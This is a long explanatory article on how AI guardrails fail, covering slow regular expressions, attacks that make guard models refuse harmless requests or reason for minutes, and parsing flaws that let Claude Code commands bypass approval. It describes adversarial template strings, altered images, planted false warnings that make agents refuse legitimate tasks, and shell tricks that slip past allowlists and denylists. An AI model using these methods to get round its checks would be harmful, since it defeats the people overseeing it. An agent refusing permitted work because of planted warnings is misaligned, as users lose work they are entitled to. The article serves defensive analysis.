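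One "anything" before the equals sign would have been enough. The redundant one gives the engine many more ways to divide up the text. Each "anything" first takes as many characters as it can, then gives them back one at a time when the rest of the pattern fails. For the text "x=x", the engine makes six attempts:

| First "anything" takes | Second "anything" takes | What comes next |
|---|---|---|
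| x=x | nothing | End of text |
| x= | x | End of text |
| x= | nothing | x |
| x | =x | End of text |
| x | = | x |
| x | nothing | The equals sign, so the match succeeds |

The match takes 23 steps, counting every small move within these attempts. It takes 33 steps with two x's after the equals sign, 45 with three, and 555 with 20. These four counts fit the formula n² + 7n + 15, where n is the number of x's, so doubling a long text roughly quadruples the number of steps.

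A text that doesn't match is more expensive, because the engine can't give up until it has tried everything. For 20 x's with no equals sign, it tries every starting point and every way of dividing what follows, which makes 1,771 combinations and takes 4,067 steps. By the same count, a text of 1,000 x's has about 168 million combinations. (Some engines avoid this particular case by first checking whether the text contains an equals sign at all.)

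A small change to the pattern can greatly increase or reduce the number of steps. If the pattern also requires a semicolon at the end, "x=x" takes 90 steps instead of 23, and the text with 20 x's after the equals sign takes 5,353 instead of 555. Neither text contains a semicolon, so the engine has to try every combination before it fails. Programmers can tell each "anything" to take as few characters as possible first. This cuts the original example to 11 steps, however many x's follow the equals sign, but it leaves the 5,353 steps unchanged because the engine still tries every combination, only in a different order.

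Some patterns are much worse than Cloudflare's simplified example. If a repeated group contains another repetition, each extra character can double the number of combinations, so 40 characters can produce about a trillion. *Why you should guard against slow regular expressions to prevent ReDoS attacks*, a guide from the security company Aikido, describes a pattern that matches valid text in microseconds but can take hours to reject text that almost matches. (ReDoS is short for "regular expression denial of service".) A programmer who tests a pattern only on short examples that match may never notice the problem.

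### Engines that read the text once

In 1968, the computer scientist Ken Thompson published a way to match patterns without backtracking. His method reads the text once, from left to right, and tracks every place in the pattern that the match could have reached. After the first x of "x=x", the match could be in the first "anything" or the second. The equals sign could belong to either of those, or it could be the one the pattern requires, which would let the match reach the third "anything". The final x adds no new places.

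The engine reads each character only once, so a text twice as long takes about twice the work. Programmers therefore call such engines *linear-time*. A longer pattern gives the engine more places to track, so an operator who accepts patterns from other people should still limit their size.

After the outage, Cloudflare planned to move the firewall to a linear-time engine, either RE2 or the Rust programming language's engine, by the end of July 2019. These engines support fewer features. RE2, as Aikido points out, has no backreferences or lookarounds. A *backreference* requires the text to repeat whatever an earlier part of the pattern matched, which is useful for finding accidentally doubled words. A *lookaround* makes a match depend on the text before or after it.

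The garden shop might want to use a lookaround in its phone number filter to ignore any number that follows the word "order". With a linear-time engine, the filter would instead find all numbers of the right length, and a few lines of ordinary code would then check the word before each one. This takes slightly more programming, but the running time stays predictable.

### The same weakness in AI software

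Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, examined 295 GitHub security advisories that mention language-model components. Inefficient regular expressions were the seventh most common type of weakness, appearing 14 times. The researchers selected advisories by keyword, so some concern general-purpose packages, and the count doesn't separate out cases that involved a guard layer.

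At least one published flaw of this type was in a guard layer. Red Hat's OpenShift AI, a platform for running AI models, includes a pattern detector, and Red Hat's *Using Guardrails for AI safety* shows how to use it to find personal data. Programs that call the detector can use its built-in patterns or send their own. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-15154 guardrails-detectors* (2026), the detector ran these patterns in Python's backtracking engine without limiting running time, pattern complexity or text length. A single request with a pattern that caused enough backtracking could occupy a worker process indefinitely, and the standard version has only four workers.

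When the detector fails, the software that calls it can either fail closed, which stops the whole AI service, or fail open, which lets users reach the model unfiltered. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-15154* mentions both outcomes, but its severity score of 6.5 reflects only a loss of availability. The score therefore fits an installation that fails closed but omits the harm from unfiltered access on one that fails open.

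To exploit this flaw, an attacker has to supply the pattern, whereas a Cloudflare engineer wrote the one that caused the outage. A chat user normally can't supply a pattern, because another program passes the text to the detector. Red Hat therefore scored the flaw on the assumption of an attacker on an adjacent network. Red Hat found the flaw in an internal audit and published it on July 8, 2026. CISA knew of no exploitation that day, according to its note in the official record, Red Hat's *Guardrails-detectors* (2026). Red Hat released the fix for the 2.25 series on August 11 in *RHSA-2026:53261*.

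Two other AI products had similar flaws. OSV's *CVE-2026-26936* (2026) describes a slow pattern in the AI anonymization engine of Kibana, a program for searching and charting data. The flaw has a severity of 4.9, and an attacker needs high privileges to exploit it. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2489* (2026) concerns Giskard, a tool for testing AI systems, which ran patterns from its users without a time limit. Neither entry reports an outage, so the evidence that a slow pattern can bring down an AI service comes from the shared mechanism and from Red Hat's analysis. Cloudflare's outage is still the large documented failure.

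### Time limits

An obvious fix is to stop any match that runs too long, but the standard regular-expression engines in Python and Java have no built-in time limit. In *Add an opt-in timeout parameter to re to mitigate catastrophic backtracking*, an online discussion among Python programmers, one participant doubted that people would agree on how high a limit should be. Another recalled writing a pattern that could run for more than ten seconds because a better solution wasn't worth the effort.

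*Class RegexGuard*, from the documentation for Groovy, a programming language related to Java, describes a workaround that puts a time limit on Java's regular-expression engine. A backtracking engine rereads the text constantly, so the workaround wraps the text in code that checks the clock as the engine reads. Once the deadline has passed, this code raises an error, and the programmer has to decide what the application does next.

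The developers of Presidio, Microsoft's open-source tool for detecting personal data, made that decision for their users. Presidio's *Add configurable timeouts to regex execution (default 60 seconds)* (2026) records a change from March that stops a pattern after one minute unless the operator sets a different limit. The software then logs the timeout and skips the pattern, so the check fails open. An accompanying test requires a timed-out search for bank account numbers to return an empty result, as if the text contained none. A gateway that relies on this result could send a customer's account number to an outside provider, and the only trace would be a line in Presidio's log. LiteLLM's gateway instead refuses the request when a custom check runs out of time.

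Even with a one-minute limit, four slow texts can occupy every process on a four-process server until the limit expires, and a text that is slow for several patterns takes several minutes. A shorter limit frees the processes sooner but cuts off more legitimate searches of long documents.

### Length limits

Limiting text length is effective when the work grows with the square or cube of the length. In the example without an equals sign, cutting the text from 1,000 characters to 100 reduces the combinations from about 168 million to about 177,000. A limit helps much less with patterns whose work doubles with every character, because one low enough to be safe would exclude most ordinary sentences.

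Length limits can also let attacks through, as they did in FastAPI Guard, a library that inspects web requests for signs of attack. NIST's *CVE-2025-53539 Detail* attributes the original flaw to extremely inefficient patterns. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-53539* (2025), a single request of some kilobytes could make a service unresponsive for hours. In version 3.0.1, the developers limited how much text the patterns could match, so attacks longer than the limit matched nothing and got through. NIST's *CVE-2025-54365 Detail* reports that attackers could bypass most of the patterns this way until version 3.0.2.

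The developers had put the limit inside the patterns, so a request that was too long to check gave the same result as one in which nothing was found. If the library had checked each request's length before running any pattern, it could have refused the long ones. This would have turned away some legitimate requests, but the operator would at least have seen the refusals.

### Releasing rules in stages

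Cloudflare already released its other software in stages. A new version went first to a location that only employees used, then to one that handled some non-paying customers, then to three more around the world, and finally to everyone. The process could take hours or days.

Firewall rules skipped these stages because customers need protection quickly when a new attack appears. Staff had been changing the rules about once every three hours, and the distribution system usually reached every Cloudflare machine worldwide in under 2.3 seconds. The July 2 rule wasn't urgent, but Cloudflare's procedure let it go everywhere at once. After the outage, Cloudflare decided to release rules in stages too, keeping the fast route for attacks already under way. It also restored the safeguard on processor time, inspected all 3,868 rules by hand and began adding performance measurements to its tests.

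A staged release would very probably have caught this pattern, since normal traffic set off the first alarm within three minutes. A staged release is less likely to catch a pattern that runs slowly only on text written by an attacker, because employees and early customers have no reason to send such text. Emergency rules still reach everyone at once, and engineers write them in a hurry. In both cases, the network depends on a linear-time engine or a limit on processor time.

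## Guard models made slow or over-strict: two studies

An attacker can use a guard model to disrupt the service it protects, even though the model has no filter patterns that could exhaust a processor, as one did at Cloudflare. The attacker can make the model refuse harmless requests or reason for so long that other requests have to wait. Researchers have shown both in experiments, but neither of the two main studies documents an attack on a service in ordinary use.

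### Harmless requests that a guard rejects

Many applications wrap a customer's words in a *prompt template*, a fixed text that adds instructions. If the garden shop's template ends with "Answer in two sentences", that sentence goes out with every question. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, studied an attack that adds a short string to the template. The application then attaches that string to every question, and the guard model labels each request unsafe even when the customer's question is ordinary.

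The researchers tested three generations of Llama Guard, Meta's family of guard models. They also tested three chat models, Vicuna, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, whose training to refuse harmful requests serves as the guard. The safe requests included general questions, programming tasks, math problems and logic puzzles. The score is the share of these requests that the model flagged or refused.

The results depended heavily on the attacker's access. Anyone can download Llama Guard with its *parameters*, the numbers that determine its behavior, and use them to work out which text will trigger it. With GPT-4o, an attacker can only send requests and read the replies.

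| Model | Safe requests blocked, attacker has the parameters | Safe requests blocked, attacker sees only replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 96.3% | Not tested |
| Llama Guard 2 | 97.2% | Not tested |
| Llama Guard 3 | 98.8% | 85.1% |
| Vicuna | 99.9% | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | Parameters not public | 52.7% |
| GPT-4o | Parameters not public | 15.5% |

These figures are for text added at the end of the request. When the text was placed at random positions, the success rate for an attacker with access to the model's parameters fell to 83.5% on Llama Guard 3 and 53.5% on the first Llama Guard. A real template keeps its text in one place, so the higher figures are more relevant. This attacker's added text averaged 28 to 42 characters, and much of it looked like nonsense. It worked best on short questions, the kind a shop's customers ask.

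Later versions of Llama Guard did worse. The average share of blocked requests across the seven parameter settings tested rose from 76% on the first version to 93% on the third. Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers were neglecting false alarms.

Text prepared on Llama Guard 3 caused Llama Guard 2 to block 65.8% of requests, but caused GPT-4o to block only 0.7%. The researchers credit step-by-step reasoning for GPT-4o's resistance. That is doubtful, because GPT-4o normally answers without a long chain of reasoning first, and other differences in training could explain the result equally well.

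They also tried *fine-tuning*, or training a finished model further on new examples. Ten examples that paired safe questions with refusals made GPT-3.5 refuse 57.4% of safe requests. They then used 20 examples to teach it to refuse when a particular polite sentence was present, and it refused 77.8%. The same methods made GPT-4o refuse 2.3% and 12.5%. To do this, an attacker must have access to the training process or persuade a developer to use a harmful set of examples.

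### Access to the template

An attacker could change a template by exploiting a flaw in the customer's software or by controlling a component that adds text to prompts. As a case study, the researchers used AnythingLLM, a program for building AI applications that lets users edit templates in its settings or in local files. They found 46 recorded vulnerabilities in it, most involving improper access to files.

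An attacker who can change files on a victim's machine can usually do worse things than block questions. Zhang and colleagues reply that this attack is harder to notice than shutting the program down, which is plausible because a customer who sees a safety refusal may blame their own wording. The attacker also doesn't need access to the machine if the victim copies a malicious template from an online article. As with Guardrails AI's policy files, few people would suspect a text file of being harmful.

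Restoring the original template ends the attack, so the main difficulty is noticing it. The harmless requests in a canary test would help, because a guard with an altered template would probably refuse them.

The researchers tried two existing defenses against jailbreaks. One randomly alters each request to try to break the attacker's text, and the other adds text designed to counteract it. The defenses reduced the attack's success rate to about 40%, but they also made the guard much less protective on ordinary data, where it caught fewer than 30% of harmful prompts and flagged more than 10% of harmless ones.

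### Planted documents, pictures and warnings

The models in this study date from 2024 or earlier, so its scores don't predict how a current guard would perform. Later work matters more because it shows that the attacker needs less access and no longer has to modify the template. In *Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025), the attacker puts the harmful text in documents that an assistant looks up before answering, which makes the assistant refuse questions the attacker has chosen.

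Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach with photographs in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, making changes that people would hardly notice and testing four guard models that inspect images. With the stronger of two levels of alteration, the guards rejected 76–86% of harmless requests, even though the attacker didn't know in advance what users would write. A customer of the garden shop could have a harmless question rejected after uploading an altered picture of a fern from a public website.

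The attacker needed access to the guard's parameters, and pictures prepared for one guard worked on another less than 4% of the time. Compressing or blurring pictures with the weaker alterations takes little computation, but it only reduced their success rate on one guard from 78% to between 61% and 71%.

The same pictures caused almost no false alarms before they were altered. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) points out that this follows from the design, since the researchers had removed pictures and questions that already caused false alarms. It also describes a guard that blocked 76–81% of harmless requests selected for their difficulty. A surge of refusals is therefore a reason to investigate, but not proof of an attack.

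Agents without a separate guard model can also be made to refuse too much. Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, put false compliance warnings in material that agents read while doing legitimate tasks. The warnings made Gemini 3 Flash fail 9.8% of 51 tasks under its normal instructions, and 86.3% when the instructions told it to put caution first. The increase was smaller for DeepSeek V4 Pro (from 21.6% to 64.7%) and GPT-5.4 (from 27.5% to 41.2%).

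Gemini completed 96% of the tasks without a warning under both sets of instructions. A developer who tested only ordinary tasks would therefore have thought that the extra caution had no downside.

Telling the agents to check a warning against authoritative records raised their completion rates on a subset of 15 tasks. Gemini's rate rose from 13% under the cautious instructions to 100%, and GPT-5.4's from 33% to 73%. But the experiment supplied correct labels for how far to trust each source, which a real service would have to determine itself. An attacker who could change the records would still stop the agents from completing their tasks.

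### Guards that reason too long

Llama Guard outputs little more than a label, but many newer guard models write an analysis first. This makes them slower even without an attacker. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) measured 0.664 seconds per text for its reasoning guard and 0.067 seconds for one that didn't reason.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, found that an attacker can make a guard model's checks take far longer. In their study, the attacker can only put text where an AI agent may read it, such as on a web page or in a public code repository. The attacker doesn't know which guard model the service uses, and can't change its settings or send the agent to the text. If the agent reads the text, the guard has to inspect it too, and the agent can't take its next action until the guard has finished.

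Earlier methods for slowing language models often rely on distractions, such as a difficult puzzle. The researchers tried six of these earlier methods on a guard based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and its reasoning grew by at most 20%. Puzzles have little effect on a guard because its instructions are to inspect them rather than solve them. The new attack uses text that resembles a safety analysis, which leads the guard to produce a much longer analysis of its own. It made the same guard's reasoning 27.7 times as long. The verdict can still be correct, since the attack only delays it.

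The researchers prepared the attack text using one guard model, TS-Guard-8B, and used it unchanged on the others, most of which are general-purpose models instructed to act as guards. They ran two versions of the attack on each model across three sets of agent tasks, and compared the model's reasoning with its reasoning on a harmless text of similar length.

| Guard model | Length of reasoning under attack, compared with normal |
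|---|---|
| TS-Guard-8B | 39.9 to 50.2 times |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 19.0 to 26.3 times |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.5 to 63.4 times |
| GLM-4.7 | 15.4 to 24.0 times |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 13.2 to 33.8 times |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 16.5 to 27.7 times |
| GPT-4o-mini | 17.4 to 24.4 times |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.8 to 23.9 times |

The paper's introduction mentions eight guard models in addition to TS-Guard, but its results cover these eight in total. Of the 48 measurements, 34 are below 30 times, so the often-quoted figure of 63 times is unusually high.

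The ratio can also mislead. DeepSeek-V3.2 has the highest ratio, but Qwen3.5-9B wrote by far the most, more than 500,000 characters in one test. Its ratio is lower because its normal analysis already runs to about 20,000 characters. For an operator who pays for computing time, the total matters more than the ratio.

### Typical delays and the 148-fold case

Zhou and colleagues also tested four complete agent systems. LangGraph connects several agents that pass work to one another, BrowserGym runs agents that use websites, OpenHands is a coding agent, and OSWorld is a test environment for agents that operate a desktop computer.

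| System | Measure | Average increase | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Delay | 1.6 to 10.3 times, depending on where the text was | 148 times |
| BrowserGym | Delay | 27.6 times | 131 times |
| OpenHands | Amount of reasoning | 5.5 to 25.9 times, depending on the file | 36.3 times |
| OSWorld | Delay | 14.4 times | One figure only |

The headline 148-fold slowdown comes from a single guard call in LangGraph, which took 730.8 seconds instead of about five. The attacker's text was in a message between agents, and the average delay for such messages was 8.0 times the normal one. If that is a simple average over all 25 tasks in the test, this one call accounts for about three quarters of it, and the other 24 took only about twice as long as usual on average.

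The effect was more consistent in BrowserGym. The guard's average time per step rose from 1.28 to 35.28 seconds across ten shopping tasks. The largest increase was in a checkout task, where the guard spent almost 22 minutes on 15 steps.

The OpenHands figures count *tokens*, the words and pieces of words that a model processes, although the paper's introduction presents the largest figure as an increase in delay. The attack also changed some verdicts in OpenHands. Without it, the guard rated no action as high-risk, but with some of the planted texts it rated legitimate work as high-risk. A single text can therefore cause both delays and false alarms.

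The OSWorld result is the weakest evidence for the attack. The guard in that test, ShieldAgent, normally stops after a short analysis, and the researchers had to force it to keep writing. That takes control over the guard's server, which the attacker they describe does not have. The test is better evidence that a guard trained to be brief is hard to slow down with text alone.

### Other users of the same guard

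In one LangGraph setup, four agents shared a guard that handled one request at a time. After one agent received the attacker's text, its requests occupied the guard for more than 12 minutes. The system completed 23.3% less work. The agents with harmless tasks waited 113 to 146 seconds, much less than 12 minutes, so they presumably got turns between the slow requests.

The following example is an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose one guard worker, meaning one running copy of the guard model, needs 0.5 seconds for an ordinary request and so handles two a second. A request that takes 148 times as long occupies it for 74 seconds:

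0.5 × 148 = 74

In that time, the worker could have served 148 ordinary requests. The garden shop's customers have to wait if the shop shares this worker with someone whose agent saw the attacker's page, even if they never saw it themselves.

The disruption also outlasts the slow request. If one request arrives each second, 74 are waiting when the worker becomes free. The worker handles two requests a second while one arrives, so it takes another 74 seconds to catch up. If 1.8 requests arrive each second, which is 90% of capacity, about 133 are waiting, and the worker takes another 11 minutes to catch up.

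With the average increase of 8.0, the slow request would take four seconds and displace only eight ordinary ones, so most customers would hardly notice. A service with ten workers would lose a tenth of its capacity to one slow request, though ten such requests at once could occupy every worker. The attacker can't choose when agents read the text, but if many agents visit the same page, their slow requests could coincide by chance.

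### The defenses that the researchers tested

Zhou and colleagues first tried screening the text with a small classifier that detects attempts to override a model's instructions. The classifier rated the probability of an attack below 0.1%, because the text reads like an ordinary safety document.

They also argue that a more capable guard is more vulnerable because it follows the misleading structure more faithfully, but their results are mixed. In the web test, the same text slowed GPT-4o-mini by 27.6 times but DeepSeek-R1, which is built for long reasoning, by only 6.9 times, partly because a reasoning model is slow to begin with. A shop couldn't predict its exposure from a guard's general ability and would have to measure it.

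The third defense was a 30-second limit on each guard call in the web test. The agent completed five of the ten tasks without an attack, and four with an attack and no limit. When the system allowed actions after a timeout, the agent completed six tasks, but it submitted a payment in a checkout where the guard had timed out ten times. When the system refused actions after a timeout, it blocked 34 of 55 actions and the agent completed three tasks. With only ten tasks, a difference of one or two means little. The unreviewed payment and the 34 blocked actions are better evidence that a time limit only changes the kind of harm, which is true of any check that fails to return a verdict.

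The limit was also so long that an attacker could still make the guard run for more than 20 times its usual 1.28 seconds. With refusals, the average step took 57.5 seconds, perhaps because the agent retried after each block. A five-second limit would have freed the guard much sooner, but would also have cut off some legitimate cases that need longer analysis.

### Limits on the guard's reasoning

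A token limit caps how much a guard can write. In the queue example, a limit of four times the usual length would cut the slow request from 74 seconds to two and the number of displaced requests from 148 to four. This protects other users well, but the slow request may end without a verdict. In the LangGraph test, a guard used up its tokens and the system let through malicious content that the guard would normally have blocked.

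Developers can avoid unfinished verdicts by building a limit on reasoning into the model. Sai, Wen and Chen (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, trained a guard called CoLaGuard to do six reasoning steps, without writing them out, before it gives a label. They compared it with a guard that writes out its reasoning and with Llama Guard 3. The accuracy column uses the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a guard misses harmful texts or flags harmless ones.

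| Guard | Time per request | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 4.41 seconds | 83.8 |
| CoLaGuard | 0.34 seconds | 83.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.11 seconds | 75.6 |

On these tests, the fixed number of steps did not reduce accuracy. It should also prevent this kind of delay, because an attacker's text can't add steps. But Sai and colleagues leave attackers who adapt to the guard for future work, so it is unknown whether such attackers could make its verdicts worse.

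The guard also no longer leaves an explanation that a person can review. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) presents a similar guard that can reconstruct its reasons on request. It makes sense to do this after the verdict, so that customers don't have to wait for it.

### Separate capacity and stored verdicts

A provider can confine the delay by giving each user separate guard capacity. If four shops each have their own guard worker, a slow request at one shop can't delay customers at the other three. But a shop with a busy sale can't use the other shops' idle workers, so the provider has to buy more workers or accept longer waits at peak times. A reasonable compromise is to reserve some capacity for each shop and share the rest.

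Limiting the number of requests per user would do little, because a single request can cause the damage. The provider has to limit processing time or tokens instead. Even then, the user whose agent read the text still can't proceed, despite having done nothing wrong.

Caching means storing a verdict and reusing it when the same input returns. If a hundred customers upload the same catalog page, the guard analyzes it only once. Caching works less well for agents, because the verdict also depends on what the agent is about to do. A page may be harmless when the agent is summarizing it but dangerous when the agent is about to make a payment. A cache that matches on the page alone will sometimes return the wrong verdict, but one that also matches on the agent's next action will rarely find a stored verdict to reuse. Caching can also repeat a false alarm long after its cause is gone, so stored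 refusals should expire quickly.

Caching does not help against an altered template when every customer asks a different question, because no earlier result in the cache applies and the guard rejects each request separately.

### Smaller classifiers

A small classifier that returns only a label can't get stuck in a long analysis, but it may refuse too many legitimate requests on its own. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) compared models for a guard at the ride-hailing company Uber. The smallest, with three billion parameters, typically took 81 milliseconds but approved only 49–67% of legitimate requests. The model that Uber deployed took 95 milliseconds and approved 99–100%. It has about 30 billion parameters but stays fast because it uses only about three billion for each token. On a set of general attacks, the deployed model wrongly approved 15% of requests, compared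 with 11% for the smallest model.

At Uber, a difference of 14 milliseconds determined whether a service was usable or turned away at least a third of its honest customers, even with no attacker involved.

Even very small classifiers are sometimes slow. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) reports a typical time of 41 milliseconds for one of its designs, but the slowest 1% of requests took about 326 milliseconds or more. A time limit set just above the typical time would cause needless timeouts.

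Replacing a reasoning guard with a classifier may also protect against one attack but expose the system to the other. Llama Guard 3 gives short verdicts, which protects it from attacks that prolong reasoning, but it rejected 98.8% of safe requests after Zhang and colleagues altered the template.

A service can combine a fast classifier with a reasoning guard by letting the classifier decide clear cases and sending only doubtful ones to the guard. An attacker could then write text that looks doubtful, so the service needs to set a fixed limit on how much of the guard's time each user can take up. Once a user reaches that limit, the service can rely on the classifier and withhold refunds, as it would with any backup check.

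## Claude Code: when the filter and the shell read a command differently

A check on an agent's actions can approve an action it should block if the computer interprets that action differently from the check. This happened several times in Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. Claude Code reads and edits files and runs commands, usually on a programmer's own computer.

### Why a coding agent's commands need a check

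A *shell* is a program that takes a typed command, works out what it means and starts other programs to carry it out. Programmers use one to search files, run tests and publish their work. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, argues that a coding agent without access to files, the shell and the network would be of limited use. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents*, a security company's analysis from October 2025, adds that standard tools are faster and more reliable than anything an agent's developers would write to replace them. (RCE stands for remote code execution.)

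The shell also lets the agent do nearly everything its user can. If the garden shop's programmer asks Claude Code to tidy a folder of product photos, the access that lets it rename a photo would also let it delete the order records or send the shop's keys to a stranger. It might do either by mistake, or because a file it read contained a hostile instruction.

Claude Code therefore compares each command with three kinds of rules. An allow rule lets a matching command run without confirmation, an ask rule makes the programmer confirm it, and a deny rule blocks it. According to Anthropic's documentation, deny rules apply first, then ask, then allow, and being more specific doesn't give a rule priority. So if the shop denies every command of its cloud provider's tool, an allow rule for one harmless command has no effect. The software around the model enforces the rules, so hostile text that alters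 the model's behavior doesn't change them.

In the standard mode, commands that no rule covers also need confirmation, unless they are on a built-in list of read-only commands. The list reduces the number of prompts, which matters because Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of prompts and paid less attention to each as the number grew. But if the software approves a command by mistake, nobody reviews it.

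### How a shell transforms a command

The shell changes a command in many ways before running it. It divides the line into separate commands and each command into words, and it removes the quotation marks that hold a phrase together. It replaces abbreviations with the values they stand for, and wildcards with the names of matching files. If one command contains another, the shell runs the inner one and inserts its output into the outer one. Then it starts the program and gives it the resulting words.

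A filter that reads the original text has to predict how the shell will interpret it. Suppose the manager of a garden shop approves a note that says "Put the usual order in the van", thinking it means ten bags of compost, but the driver has a newer list and loads the shop's entire stock of roses. With shell commands, the parser differential may concern where one command ends and the next begins, so that the filter finds one harmless command where the shell finds two. LiteLLM's word filter for Python failed for a related reason, because a program could assemble a forbidden word while running.

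The text of a command doesn't always contain enough information to predict the result. The value of an abbreviation and the files that match a wildcard depend on the state of the computer at that moment. (File paths cause similar trouble, because a link can make one path lead to another file.)

A filter could correctly predict how the shell will interpret a command and still misjudge what the program will do, because each program interprets its own options after the shell has finished. Many programs that people use to read files also have options that write a file or start another program.

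*ParseGap* (Li, 2026) counts 171 public advisories from July 2025 to October 2026 about bypassing shell command approval. Of these, 58 concern ten mainstream coding agents, including Claude Code, and the other 113 concern OpenClaw, an open-source agent.

### Four advisories for Claude Code

The earliest of four such advisories for Claude Code, OSV's *Claude Code's Permissive Default Allowlist Enables Unauthorized File Read and Network Exfiltration* (2025), attributes the flaw to an overly broad list of commands that Claude Code considered safe. An attacker could use these commands to read a file and send its contents over the network without the programmer seeing a permission prompt. The advisory doesn't mention Claude Code misreading a command.

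The other three flaws were errors in command parsing. OSV's *Claude Code rg vulnerability does not protect against approval prompt bypass* (2025) describes one that let an untrusted command run without confirmation. The flaw in GitLab's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025) let an attacker bypass the check for whether a command is read-only and run any code. OSV's *Claude Code has a Command Injection in find Command Bypasses User Approval* (2026) describes how an attacker could run other commands through `find`, a program that normally searches for files.

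| Flaw | Published | Consequence | Severity (CVSS 4.0) | Fixed in version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-55284 | August 2025 | A file's contents leave the computer | 7.1 | 1.0.4 |
| CVE-2025-58764 | September 2025 | An untrusted command runs | 8.7 | 1.0.105 |
| CVE-2025-66032 | December 2025 | Any code runs | 8.7 | 1.0.93 |
| CVE-2026-24887 | February 2026 | Untrusted commands run | 7.7 | 2.0.72 |

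According to all four advisories, exploiting the flaw reliably required an attacker to get untrusted content into Claude Code's *context window*, the text the model works from. That isn't hard, since programmers often open other people's projects and ask an agent to explain them. The model also has to follow the planted instruction, which it often won't. Anthropic reports that, in a test of such attacks, about 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7, rising to 5–6% when the attacker could adapt and try 100 times. None of the four advisories reports a real attack.

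The February flaw scores one point lower than the September flaw, but this is poor evidence that it was less dangerous. The two ratings differ only in the field that records whether an attack depends on special conditions. Only OSV's February entry records such a dependence, although both entries describe the same precondition. The August flaw's lower score is better justified, because that flaw exposed data but didn't let an attacker change anything.

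The December flaw's score of 8.7 comes from *CVE-2025-66032* (2025), an entry by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. On the older scale, INCIBE gives it 9.8 and GitLab gives it 8.8. As with Guardrails AI's installer, the scores differ over whether the attack needs some action by the user. GitLab's view that it does is more convincing, because someone has to put the agent to work on the hostile material.

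Anthropic fixed the flaw disclosed in December before the one disclosed in September, since the December flaw's fix came in the earlier release, 1.0.93. Anyone who had installed the September fix was therefore already protected from the December flaw when its advisory appeared. Claude Code's standard automatic updates delivered all four fixes, while people who updated by hand had to install them. For the August flaw, Anthropic also forced every version before 1.0.24 to update.

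These four are a selection. In November 2025, OSV's *@anthropic-ai/claude-code has Sed Command Validation Bypass that Allows Arbitrary File Writes* (2025) described another parsing error, with a severity of 8.7. IT Brief New Zealand's *Claude Code flaw leaves deny rules vulnerable in long workflows* (2026) reported in April that older versions had stopped enforcing deny rules on very long commands and asked the user instead. VPNCentral's *Critical Claude Code flaw could bypass deny rules with long command chains* says Anthropic has fixed this. The problem isn't limited to Claude Code. A June 2026 survey by the security company Adversa AI found related weaknesses in ten of eleven open-source agents, according to SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026).

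### Better parsing

Developers can fix a parsing error directly by correcting the parser, or more generally by treating any command it can't fully parse as unsafe. Anthropic's current documentation describes both approaches. Claude Code splits a compound command into its parts and runs it without a prompt only if every part qualifies. It asks the programmer about any command it can't fully parse and any command longer than 10,000 characters. It also asks when a command contains a wildcard and the program has risky options, because the name of a matching file could be read as one of those options.

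Li's experiments show how much a check can achieve by parsing commands. Li tested the command checks of eight coding agents, not including Claude Code, by giving each command to both the check and a real shell in an isolated container. Monitors recorded which programs started and which files changed. A check failed if it approved a command whose effects broke the policy.

In two of the agents, a bug in a shared parsing library hid a second command from the check, so even an explicit deny rule did not block it. A third agent's parser detected a command nested inside another and required confirmation, but the user's allow rule for the outer command overrode that requirement. Claude Code gives ask rules precedence over allow rules, which is meant to prevent this kind of mistake.

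Better parsing doesn't help when a filter's rules are wrong about what a program can do. Li tried 55 commands in which a program allowlisted as read-only wrote a file or started another program. Each agent's check approved between 9 and 47 of them. Continue, the only agent that had passed Adversa AI's survey, approved the fewest. An early version of Li's defense, which parsed commands strictly but had no rules about options, still approved 32.

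Stricter checks also require confirmation more often. The three that approved the fewest of 968 hostile commands (0.9–2.5%) required confirmation for 11–23% of 161 harmless read-only commands. Two others approved 43% and 46% of the hostile commands and required confirmation for 2% of the harmless ones. A programmer who has to confirm one in five harmless commands has good reason to stop reading the prompts.

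### Shorter allowlists and longer denylists

Anthropic addressed the August flaw by changing the allowlist. Removing a program from an allowlist is quick and certain to work for that program, but the agent must then ask permission each time it needs to run it. Keeping the program and banning its dangerous options is less disruptive, but Trail of Bits objects that this requires knowing every option of all the listed programs, which together have hundreds of options. It calls allowlists of "safe" commands "fundamentally flawed" without a sandbox, and advises developers who have no better protection to shorten those lists drastically.

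A denylist leaves the agent freer because it interrupts only commands that someone thought to forbid. Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, studied 1,709 denylists published with projects on GitHub. For each list, they checked whether the computer had another command with the same effect as a forbidden one. A language model suggested candidates from the programs' manuals, and the researchers ran each one in a sandbox on marked files to see whether it read, changed or deleted them.

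The study covered seven kinds of file operation. Depending on the operation, 69.0–98.6% of the denylists that blocked it in one form missed at least one other form. To block an operation completely, a denylist needed on average 217 more commands for reading files, 97 for writing and 54 for deletion, but only three for changing permissions.

Chen and Lin tested three explanations for why commands were missing from the lists. Little-known commands were more likely to be missing, which suggests that the people who wrote the lists hadn't thought of them. Commands with several uses were missing from more lists than commands with one, perhaps because people wanted to keep them for ordinary work. The evidence went against the third explanation, that it was hard to tell what the missing commands could do, because most of them had short public descriptions that mentioned the operation.

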